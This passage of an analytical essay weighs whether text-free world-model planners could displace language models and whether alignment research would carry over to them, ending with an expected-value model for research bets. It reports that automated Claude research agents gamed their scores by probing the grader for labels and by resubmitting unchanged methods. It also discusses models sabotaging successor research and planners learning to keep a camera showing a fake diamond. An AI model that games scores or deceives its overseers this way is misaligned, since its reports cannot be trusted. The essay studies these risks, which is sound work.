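Counting bytes overstates how much information vision provides, because one second of video in a kitchen looks almost the same as the next. Children born blind also learn how objects behave. The argument about actions is stronger, because books contain few precise records of a movement followed by its physical result. LeCun defines a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", according to AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026).

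Investors have put large sums into the idea. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). LeCun wants systems that have persistent memory and "can plan complex action sequences" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February and agreed in September to sell itself to the chipmaker AMD for about $8.2 billion in stock (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). French Tech Journal lists a $220 million round for another world-model company, General Intuition.

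Not all of this money supports planning agents. World Labs' models generate and simulate 3D scenes. They could help train a robot, but they don't choose its actions. Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI, and AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would adopt the label to raise funding.

The technical results are more relevant, but small. LeWorldModel plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models, and the LeJEPA theorem gives LeWorldModel's training objective some mathematical support. The newest result is a November 2026 preprint on counterfactuals by Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, described in Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026). Suppose a model predicts that a boat heading east will travel 10 metres east, and an unknown current leaves it 3 metres north of that point. If the current adds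 to the motion, the boat would have ended up 13 metres north had it headed north, which is the 10 metres the model predicts for that heading plus the 3 metres it failed to predict.

The preprint proves that training only on what happened can't settle such questions, however much data is used. Using the observed outcome in this way raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96% in four physics simulators, without retraining. That could help a planner tell a bad decision from bad luck, but it doesn't show that the planner can do anything a language model's customers would pay for. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes earlier preprints from LeCun's circle as showing that current models remain brittle, which fits LeWorldModel's near-total failure when small objects rarely moved.

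### Language models through autumn 2026

Language models have meanwhile improved at several things that should be difficult for them if they are a dead end. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task would take a skilled human if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May 2026 its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measurements beyond that length.

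The best score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected version of the problem set.

ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on LeCun's argument, because its players must work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Humans can solve every environment. The results are strong evidence that a system that started from text can learn how a new environment responds,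 but they don't refute LeCun's claim about physical skill, because these environments are much simpler than a kitchen.

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so reinforcement learning is no longer an advantage that only non-language agents have. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement-learning environments where language models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He takes this as a bad sign for language models, since a system that could soon learn on the job wouldn't need to be taught so many skills beforehand. He may be right, but planners like LeWorldModel also stop learning when training ends, unless someone adds a way for them to adapt.

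In late 2026 the strongest general systems are still language models. On the Artificial Analysis index, FutureSearch gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 64.6, Gemini 4 Carbon 60.0 and GPT-6 Astra 56.9. A planner that doesn't use text can't take most tests of this kind, so such an index would be a poor way to detect planners displacing language models, and interactive environments without words would be better.

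Some new work on world models points towards hybrids. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, takes a scene and a written description of an action and predicts a video of what follows, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). It predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs what a camera would record. Its overseers therefore get actions described in words and predictions they can watch, neither of which LeWorldModel provides, but they still couldn't tell a real diamond from a perfect fake by watching the video.

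### Scott Alexander's Lindy estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander addresses people who dismiss near-term AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) because they think it needs a new paradigm. His argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, has four steps:

1. AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. The missing advance may then be about as large as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.
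2. The transformer is nine years old. Lindy's law holds that something that has lasted a given time should last about as long again, so the next comparable advance is about nine years away.
3. The distribution has a long tail, so the 25th percentile is three years, not half of nine.
4. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. That computing power now exists, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could scale it quickly.

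The usual formula behind Lindy's law reproduces his numbers. If $T$ years have passed since the last advance, the probability of none in the next $t$ years is

$$P(\text{none})=\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

With $T=9$, this probability is three quarters at three years and one half at nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, $T=16$ and the 25th percentile is about five years.

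The estimate is very sensitive to the choice of milestone. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. If that counted as a large enough advance, $T$ would be 2 and the 25th percentile would be eight months. The rule also works badly just after an advance. In 2018 it would have given a 50% chance of another transformer-sized advance by 2019, and only an 11% chance of none by 2026. Alexander argues that even if the easy discoveries are running out, fields usually attract enough new researchers to compensate. He expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law implies, especially once AI systems contribute to the research.

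Planners differ most from other possible successors at the fourth step. Records of actions and their physical results accumulate only as fast as robots can act, whereas computing power can be bought in a day. This objection has limits, since V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from ordinary video. In *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, Byrnes quotes Yarrow Bouchard, who thinks it extremely unlikely that even a paradigm discovered soon would quickly become a working AGI. Byrnes, a researcher who doesn't expect language models to scale to AGI either, was arguing against Bouchard.

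Alexander also thinks that frontier laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If so, language models won't be displaced until that improvement stalls, and the measurements above show little sign of a stall. AMI can pursue a new paradigm regardless of what frontier laboratories do, though it would probably need far more than a billion dollars to compete at the same scale.

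Even if the estimate is right, it covers any advance of that size, including those that improve language models rather than replace them. For example, a language model that learned continually from experience might qualify.

### A prediction that failed

A forum user called testingthewaters made a much bolder forecast in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*. The post promised results within six months, before 1 February 2026, and a comment from 31 July 2025 already linked to it, so it dates from late July 2025. The author gave about 75% to a new model that:

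- did not adapt a pretrained transformer or distil a larger model;
- came from, or drew on, a line of research that included the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small recurrent network that had done well on puzzles;
- matched GPT-4 in language;
- had at least ten times fewer parameters.

The post also predicted that the model would learn constantly and have effectively no limit on its context.

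Readers were sceptical. One gave the forecast a 10% chance, and another put the chance of a new architecture surpassing transformers within two years at nearer 1%. The organisation behind the ARC benchmarks then found that replacing HRM with an ordinary transformer gave about the same performance. The forecaster became less confident but still worried about the wider line of research. *2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast false in January 2026, a few weeks before its deadline.

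The forecasts came closest to being fulfilled in May 2026, when HRM's developer, Sapient Intelligence, released HRM-Text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *HRM-Text*) trained this one-billion-parameter model from scratch for about $1,500, and it competes with open models two to seven times its size. Six of its benchmarks also appear in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. HRM-Text scores higher than GPT-4 on one, the reading test DROP (82.2 to 80.9), and much lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (60.7% to 86.4%). It can process only 4,096 tokens at once, according to There's AI For That's *HRM Text 1B*.

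The architecture also accounts for only part of the gain. On MMLU, changes to the training objective and attention raised an ordinary transformer from 40.6% to 53.2%, and switching to HRM added another 7.6 points. So the forecast was wrong on timing and level, but right that a small company could produce a surprisingly efficient alternative. HRM-Text learned from written instructions and answers, so it would not have brought text-free planners any closer.

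### Markets that ask about architecture

In October 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, gave the HRM forecast a 9% chance of coming true, under somewhat different criteria listed in *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released*. Their estimate was better calibrated than the post's.

A broader market, Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, resolves as "yes" if, by the end of 2026, a model that differs meaningfully from a standard transformer is roughly on par with language models at most tasks and beats them in some important respect. Six traders put this at 39% in September 2025, and 22 traders put it at 28% in May 2026. An automated trader argued for 75% because of Mamba-3, a different kind of sequence model, and was then told to reread the criteria. Even a language model that generates text by diffusion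 could meet the criteria, so the market's probability is nearly useless as a forecast of displacement.

### How much warning to expect

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, which suggests there would be years of warning before another kind of system replaced language models. Alexander expects much less warning. If scaling stalls, he imagines a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have, followed by progress at the old rate.

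AMI's plans suggest a slower start. *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, an encyclopedia article, says a saleable product is about five years away. Outsiders may learn little in the meantime. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that Michael Rabbat, an AMI co-founder, said the company would talk about its projects when it was ready and planned no announcements about products or timetables. AMI has promised to release code, which would help outsiders if it covers the important models.

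A successor designed by language models could give the least warning, because they might develop it inside one laboratory and scale it on existing hardware. If a small research group had two years after the first signs of displacement, it could build the simulated room with a glass diamond then. With only six months, it would need to have the environment and the probes ready beforehand.

### Probabilities that people defend

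| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| testingthewaters, July 2025 | A small GPT-4-level model from new research within six months | About 75%, later lowered |
| A reader of that post | The same | 10% |
| Another reader | A new architecture surpasses transformers within two years | About 1% |
| Manifold traders, May 2026 | A significant new frontier architecture by the end of 2026 | 28% |
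| Scott Alexander, May 2026 | An advance as large as the transformer within three years | 25% |
| Scott Alexander, May 2026 | The same within nine years | 50% |

None of these is a forecast of displacement. They come from a blogger's rule of thumb, pseudonymous commenters and a few people trading play money, while the most committed experts have a financial interest because they have companies to fund. LeCun argues that language models won't lead to real intelligence, but that isn't an estimate of how likely planners are to overtake them by a given date.

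Converting these figures into a chance of displacement requires a guess about how often a new paradigm would be a text-free planner that overtakes language models. The estimates here assume half the time, which is generous to LeCun. Alexander's rule gives a 36% chance of a large enough advance within five years, and so an 18% chance of displacement. The more sceptical reader's 1% over two years becomes about 2.5% over five at a constant rate, and so about 1% for displacement. The resulting range of 1% to 18% by 2031 is wide, and LeCun would presumably put the chance above 18%. Hybrids are much more likely than replacement, since several research groups have already built them.

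## The case that language-model alignment research carries over

If text-free planners have at most an 18% chance of overtaking language models by 2031, researchers could reasonably keep working on language models and hope that the results carry over. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, alignment researcher Tim Hua argues that even if the first AI capable of taking over isn't a language model, today's alignment research would still reduce the risk in two ways. In direct transfer, researchers apply the same methods to the new system. In indirect transfer, well-aligned language models help people build, study and oversee it.

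Hua assumes that the new system is at least as capable as today's language models but not wildly superhuman, and that people can train it to do particular things. The alternatives in the post include language models that learn by updating a memory bank, hybrids with symbolic systems, and agents that learn to act before they know much about the world. LeWorldModel is nearly the opposite of the last kind, because it learns a world model first and pursues a goal only when given one. Hua doesn't discuss text-free planners specifically, so each part of the argument needs checking against them.

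The post also leaves aside opportunity cost, what the same researchers could have achieved by working on something else. It can therefore show that language-model work keeps some value if language models are displaced, but not that it is the best preparation.

### Direct transfer

Hua is most confident about behavioural evaluations, which test what a system does without looking inside it. Hua argues that these should run on a new kind of AI without modification, as should tools such as Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in adversarial conversations. That holds for any system that can read and write, but LeWorldModel accepts only images and actions, so Petri wouldn't work on it. Engineers could stage equivalent scenes in a simulator, but a planner that keeps the diamond safe in 1,000 episodes might be protecting only the diamond's appearance if no episode included a fake.

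Sparse decomposition, which includes sparse autoencoders, looks more promising. Hua gives three reasons to expect it to transfer: any one task needs only a small part of what a general system knows, a few active parts are easier to follow than thousands, and different AIs may learn similar representations. If they do, researchers could translate an unfamiliar component into a language model's concepts. The chess circuits that Lin and colleagues found support the first two reasons. The third is much weaker because vision and language models agree so little on details. Known faults of sparse autoencoders, such as underestimating how active a feature is, don't come from text, so fixes for them should also carry over.

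Hua also expects researchers to rerun experiments on model organisms, which are models trained to have a flaw so that others can study it. In one such experiment, a team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. This design suits ontology identification well. Researchers could train two planners in the simulated room, rewarding one for keeping the real diamond and the other for keeping something that looks like it. Auditors who didn't know which was which would then use the planners' latent states and ordinary episodes to try to tell them apart, so the test wouldn't require text.

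The post makes two exceptions. Research on chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out, transfers poorly to systems that don't write any. A new architecture might also generalise differently. A test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about another system, and a flaw that researchers train into a model might not resemble one that arises naturally.

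The second exception matters more here because it means a method can transfer without the findings about it. For example, Mallen and colleagues got their encouraging results with probes from models pretrained on human text. Researchers can fit the same probe to a planner, but they don't have the same reason to trust it on hard cases.

One reader replied to Hua that much alignment research assumes only that a system learns, and that work on AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if the AI is misaligned) often assumes only that it runs on a computer. This is a good argument for safety work in general. For example, denying a vault controller access to the camera's software helps regardless of what the controller's latent state represents. But such a safeguard doesn't help anyone identify what in that state represents the diamond.

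### Indirect transfer

Language models will probably help to develop whatever replaces them. Hua warns that misaligned models could sabotage the work or steer the successor towards their own goals. If people can trust the models, they could monitor the successor and do much of the research on it. Hua adds that, besides not scheming, the models must try their best on work that is hard to check and not claim success too early. However, better-aligned language models might also help people build the dangerous successor sooner.

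*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives an optimistic version of this argument. AI systems as capable as people could begin by building a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, perhaps using the same methods that people used on them. They wouldn't have to align a superintelligence straight away. Displacement makes this first step harder, because a planner might be only slightly more capable than the language models that built it and still represent the world in a completely different way.

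Honesty doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfectly honest language model overseeing a text-free planner has only the information it can get from camera images, actions and any probes. If a perfect fake has replaced the diamond on the pedestal and the probes don't detect it, the language model will honestly report that the diamond is safe.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The indirect route depends on AI systems being good at alignment research, which they already are on some tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), asked Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached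 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods used contrast-consistent search on pairs made by swapping the order of two answers and scored 0.93, so the agents can use elicitation tools. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways nobody had predicted, such as changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct label.

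Anthropic's next study was broader. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. For each benchmark, the score was

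$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

so raising a result from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to perfection. The agents maximised the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. Closing 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap gives a geometric mean of 0, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting one benchmark.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also beat the untrained models on benchmarks that the agents never saw, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. However, the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result, and the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly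 150 attempts, which biases it upwards.

The test most relevant to indirect transfer had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 reached 72%. However, Sonnet 5 optimised for results on Petri audits, which also provided the final score. The two models also belong to the same family, so the experiment did not test a change of architecture.

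Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported method. Most of the cheating attempts were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance. The team later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops "reliably" and narrows the claim.

### A problem without a score

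The narrower title excludes the hardest form of ontology identification. Chen and colleagues give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, unlike the ten they chose.

Suppose agents design 150 reporters for a real vault, and people can supply labels only for easy cases. All 150 fit those labels perfectly and tie on the leaderboard, but only 15 are direct translators and the rest are human simulators. Picking a winner at random gives a 10% chance of getting a direct translator. If people break the tie by judging answers on hard cases, the chance falls further, because people looking at a perfect fake will prefer the human simulators' answer that it is a diamond.

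In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describe a general danger of using AIs to do alignment research, which exists even if the AIs aren't scheming. Some tasks have no clear criterion for success, and people judge them in systematically flawed ways. Training an AI on human approval then concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI-written arguments may come to rely on concepts that are alien to people. Overseers would then have an ontology identification problem with the research as well as with the planner.

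They also worry that studies may share a source of error. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a reporter is honest. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on labels from the same camera, and there is a 10% chance that someone has faked what the camera shows, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Automated researchers could produce hundreds of such studies without bringing that chance below 10%.

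The simulated room with a glass diamond avoids much of this difficulty because the simulator can mark every answer. This makes ontology identification the kind of problem that automated researchers do well on. Bowkis and colleagues similarly recommend practising on tasks that an expert can mark but a non-expert can't. In the room, the simulator takes the place of the expert, and the non-experts are people who see only the camera images.

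Both Anthropic studies suggest how to set this up. Chen and colleagues found that optimising a single benchmark didn't produce methods that generalised, so the agents should train against several kinds of tampering and face an unfamiliar kind in the final test. They also shouldn't be able to query the score freely, or they could extract the diamond's location from it. Even then, no score can show whether a reporter that works in the simulator will work in a real vault, so somebody has to judge that.

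Agents can also work on proofs of identifiability theorems, where the criterion for success is clear. A program can check such a proof, as one already has for the LeJEPA results, but it can't check whether a furnished room satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

### Wentworth on research that looks good

John Wentworth, who developed the theory of natural latents, has a more basic objection. In a forum exchange, he called it extremely obvious that AI safety will change paradigm before superintelligence. He fears that an AI assistant will produce research that "looks good to a human user, but won't generalize across the paradigm shifts". He calls handing the entire problem to early AI systems "a recipe for slop", meaning output that passes a shallow review but is wrong. He argues that people must themselves understand what will generalise beyond current systems in order to recognise slop.

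The other participant replied that many fields have no single, central hard problem. Progress in AI comes largely from better data, optimisers and hardware, which people can improve separately, and new architectures often reuse components of old ones. Wentworth answered that such fields have already solved their central problems, so only the small ones remain. The other participant responded that people often don't notice when a field's central problems have been solved, so it may be reasonable to bet on a paradigm that doesn't obviously suffice.

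A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion said that when a team develops a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out the requirements, such as which tools the robot must hold. If those are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. Ontology identification is more like this stage than the later stage of refining components. If a probe's labels track how the diamond looks rather than whether it is there, years of improving the probe's accuracy will only make it better at detecting how the diamond looks.

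The critic also argued that people could safely hand over research without checking whether each result generalises, if they had other evidence that the AI's judgement was good. Wentworth replied that getting such evidence, and ensuring that the AI's successors stay aligned, is already the core of the problem. They disagree partly because Wentworth is thinking of far superintelligence, while Hua assumes a successor that isn't wildly superhuman, for which current methods have a better chance of working.

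### Byrnes on what planners would lack

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of "brain-like" AI, his term for agents that combine a learned world model, planning and reinforcement learning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that AI systems achieve difficult things in two main ways. Planning agents search for whatever actions achieve their goals. Language models get most of their abilities by imitation, and "the thing they're imitating is non-ruthless humans". He expects a planner trained not to lie to learn something closer to "it's bad to get caught lying". In the vault, a planner trained to "keep the diamond safe" would similarly learn to "keep the camera showing a diamond".

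If Byrnes is right, the apparent success of alignment training on language models depends on something that planners lack. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* is more hopeful but agrees about the advantage. It argues that language models learn human concepts and values before they become strong agents, so developers can point them at a goal without having to define it. Developers of a planner trained without text could not do this.

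Several readers thought Byrnes was too pessimistic. One thought there was a more than 50% chance that training in good character would survive further reinforcement learning and produce "nice AIs". Byrnes answered that such training works because, in human writing, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest behaviour. The further a model's weights drift from what it learned from that writing, the less reason there is to expect the training to work. This dispute is about language models, and a planner that has never processed human writing has not learned the link between promising honesty and behaving honestly.

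Another reader proposed separating the world model from the part of the agent that chooses actions. People could then simulate each plan in the world model and reject any that kills an unusual number of people. Byrnes asked how they would know which plans do that. He imagined a world model with ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion links between them, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers. Somebody would have to solve the ontology identification problem of working out which nodes represent people dying.

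A probe for one concept needs labels for that concept only, not for all ten million nodes in Byrnes's example, so the task is somewhat easier than the example suggests. His point about learning is harder to answer. He suggests that a system working at human speed might edit its world model about five times a second, or 432,000 times a day. A probe might therefore become unreliable within days, and overseers who stopped the system to refit the probe would fall behind competitors who didn't. Current planners of the LeWorldModel type avoid this problem only because they stop learning after training.

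### What transfers to ontology identification

Experimental designs transfer best to planning agents. Language-model researchers have learned to train on easy cases and test on hard ones, to hide an objective in a model and see whether auditors can find it, and to keep one benchmark secret from whoever is optimising the others. All of these designs work on a planner in a simulator. Probes and sparse decomposition also transfer, though they are more useful for finding variables than for naming them.

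The work language models can do may be worth even more. An automated researcher in the August study cost about $4 an hour, while the human participants received $150. Such agents could program the simulated room, write the code that labels its states and test hundreds of probe designs. They would be much less useful for labelling real footage, because a good fake could fool them too.

Conversational audits, honesty training, character training and monitoring of written reasoning transfer very little to planning agents, because they all depend on a system that already uses the word "diamond" roughly as people do. They may still be the most valuable alignment work for as long as language models lead.

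## Expected value of each research bet against more language-model work

Language-model work would keep some of its value after displacement, but a researcher choosing between it and another research bet needs to know which would be worth more on average. Hua does not settle that question. A small decision model shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

### The break-even probability

Let $p$ be the probability that planners displace language models. One extra researcher-year then has four possible values:

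| One extra researcher-year on | Language models persist | Planners displace them |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model alignment | $A$ | $B$ |
| One of the four bets | $a$ | $b$ |

The bet has the higher expected value when

$$(1-p)a+pb>(1-p)A+pB,$$

which rearranges to

$$p(b-B)>(1-p)(A-a).$$

The left side is the bet's advantage if displacement happens, weighted by its probability. The right side is its disadvantage if displacement doesn't happen, weighted in the same way. If $A>a$ and $b>B$, solving for $p$ gives the break-even condition:

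$$p>\frac{A-a}{(A-a)+(b-B)}.$$

The numbers below are purely illustrative. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying all four values by the same amount leaves the result unchanged.

| Assumption | $A$ | $B$ | $a$ | $b$ | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 47% |
| Language-model work transfers better | 10 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 64% |
| The bet is so neglected that effort on it yields three times as much | 10 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 3% |
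| As in the previous row, but waiting would still secure half of $b$ | 10 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 7% |

The forecasts discussed earlier put the chance of displacement by 2031 at 1% to 18%. In the starting case, the bet has a lower expected value than more language-model work throughout that range, but in the third row it has a higher one across almost all of it.

In the third row, most of the bet's value comes from the scenario in which language models persist. At $p=3\%$ the bet is worth about 9.8, and that scenario contributes 8.7. The bet wins because tripling its yield makes it almost as useful as language-model work even if planners never take over. If it had no value if language models persisted ($a=0$, $b=36$), the threshold would be 24%, above the top of the forecast range.

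Doubling $b$ in the third row only lowers the threshold from 3% to about 1.4%, whereas lowering $a$ from 9 to 6 raises it to 11%. Anyone arguing for one of these bets should therefore first ask what it would contribute if displacement never happened.

### How neglected the bets are

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means improving a language model by training it on judgements of its outputs. Its "Ontology Identification" category contains only two research agendas, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. The review's online entry on *Natural Abstractions* estimates that one to ten people work on that agenda. About three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents that includes translating between an AI's ontology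 and ours. Another 20 to 40 people work on extracting latent knowledge, mostly from language models.

These figures are rough. Arb spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader complained that the titles listed for one agenda didn't match any real publications. The survey also covers only people who work on AI safety. Slot attention, C-JEPA and the LeJEPA theorem came from machine-learning researchers with other aims, so counting only safety researchers makes structured latent designs look much more neglected than they are. The same is true of probing world models. Both groups seem to neglect testing whether a probe stays accurate while a planner optimises the probe's output.

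It is reasonable to assume that an extra person would add three times as much in a much smaller field, because this requires only mildly diminishing returns. Suppose 500 people work on one problem and five work on another that is otherwise equally promising. The larger field is 100 times the size of the smaller one, which is about 6.6 doublings. If the value of an extra person falls by 15% with each doubling, an extra person is worth about three times as much in the smaller field.

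But the two fields may not be "otherwise equally promising". A field can be small because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. A newcomer to a large field can also use its software, datasets and experienced colleagues, while the first people to build a planner testbed may spend months making the simulator work. So a factor of three is a judgement, and the headcount makes it plausible but can't establish it.

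Money seems less scarce than people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building. In September 2026 it launched a programme that offers new AI safety organisations $200,000 to $2 million at their earliest stage. None of these totals is split between planning agents and language models, but they suggest that a good team could find funding for a small testbed, so the main loss would be the work its members would otherwise have done.

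Funding may still arrive late. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention are usually years apart. By its measure, interpretability gets about 37 times as much research attention as its roughly $1 million in itemised grants would predict. The grant figure must miss most of what companies spend on their own interpretability teams, so the ratio does not show that interpretability is underfunded. But a funding lag of years would be a serious problem if planners began to displace language models with six months' warning.

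### What a testbed would cost

Nobody seems to have published a budget for a testbed like the simulated room with a glass diamond, but grants for other alignment projects give a rough idea. The Alignment Project, an international fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million for the same fund. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project coalition will each receive up to $165,000 a year.

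A first version of the room might need two or three people for a year, which would fit comfortably within one Alignment Project grant. This is a judgement based on the size of the models, since a planner with 15 million parameters is cheap to train, even 54 times. A version with realistic images, several robot bodies and convincing forms of tampering could cost many times more.

AI assistants could reduce the labour. Even at the roughly $22 an hour each agent cost in Wen and colleagues' study, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $5,300. Someone would still have to check that the room tests the right thing, for example that no tiny rendering difference makes the glass diamond easy to spot.

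### How long the results would stay useful

Language models may not be displaced for years, so some of today's results may be out of date by then. But the field's history suggests that methods can outlast the systems they were first developed for. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models on human judgements, back to a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences in deep reinforcement learning. After that, the genealogy lists no separate events for reward modelling, but papers on it continue until 2025 under the name RLHF.

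Agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, did less well. According to the genealogy, it stopped convincing donors once experiments on language models came to dominate, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where it began, officially moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The genealogy includes a caveat that a direction with no recent events may still be active, and its event counts depend on what its creator collected. These are only two examples, but they favour bets that leave behind a reusable method, such as a test with a known true state, over bets that produce results about one architecture.

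The model can account for research results losing value as they age. Suppose they lose half their value every four years and displacement comes in four years. In the third row of the illustrative table, $b$ then falls from 36 to 18 and $B$ from 4 to 2, which raises the threshold from 3% to about 6%. The values of $a$ and $A$ stay the same if people can use the results immediately. Ageing therefore weakens the case for a bet, but less so if the bet is useful before displacement.

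### Leaving the work to later AI assistants

A more serious objection is that AI systems may soon do this research faster and more cheaply. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that AI systems as capable as people could do far more alignment research in a few months than the field has done so far. If so, most of $b$ might be available later even if no one does this research now.

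Only the value that would otherwise be lost should count toward $b$. If assistants would later supply a share $w$ of the bet's value after displacement, $b$ becomes $(1-w)b$. In the third row, $w=0.5$ raises the threshold to 7% and $w=0.8$ raises it to 24%. At $w=8/9$, $(1-w)b$ is no larger than $B$, so displacement gives the bet no advantage.

The same assistants could do language-model research. If they would supply the same share of each of the four values, every term in the formula would shrink by the same proportion and the threshold wouldn't change. Waiting hurts a bet only if its benefits come later than those of language-model work, or if assistants are better at the kind of research it requires. Both are plausible here, since $b$ matters only after displacement and much of the work is experiments with clear scores.

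*Can we safely automate alignment research* is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and suggests using that research to help automate the rest safely. By this standard, AI assistants could soon take over training planners, comparing probe designs and fitting maps between latent states. Choosing which concepts to test is harder to automate. If the list includes "a diamond is visible" but not "the diamond is real", even thousands of well-run experiments could fail to distinguish the two.

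The case for building testbeds early is that a simulator can check AI assistants' answers, which would increase the work assistants could safely do later. Research on structured designs also loses value if delayed, because developers may settle on an architecture before assistants study the alternatives. Most other elicitation experiments could wait if the testbed and a few trusted probes already existed.

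### Side effects on capabilities

A bet might also help developers build the planners that overseers aren't ready for. Structured designs carry the highest risk because a better latent state makes a better product. For example, C-JEPA's slots made planning on Push-T much faster. Elicitation carries some risk too, since Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's planner earned more reward when a probe defined its goal. A convergence test could help developers reuse parts of one agent in another. A testbed seems safer, although publishing a planner's failures shows developers what to fix.

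If these effects subtract two units of value whether or not displacement happens, the third row becomes $a=7$ and $b=34$, and the threshold rises from 3% to 9%. Helping planners improve could also raise $p$, and the formula leaves out the harm from making a dangerous outcome more likely.

Language-model alignment work also has the side effect of contributing to capability gains. Papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 by the genealogy's count, because RLHF went from a safety topic to standard practice. Hua acknowledges such side effects but thinks they raise no substantially new concern. A fair comparison would count capability gains against both the bets and language-model work.

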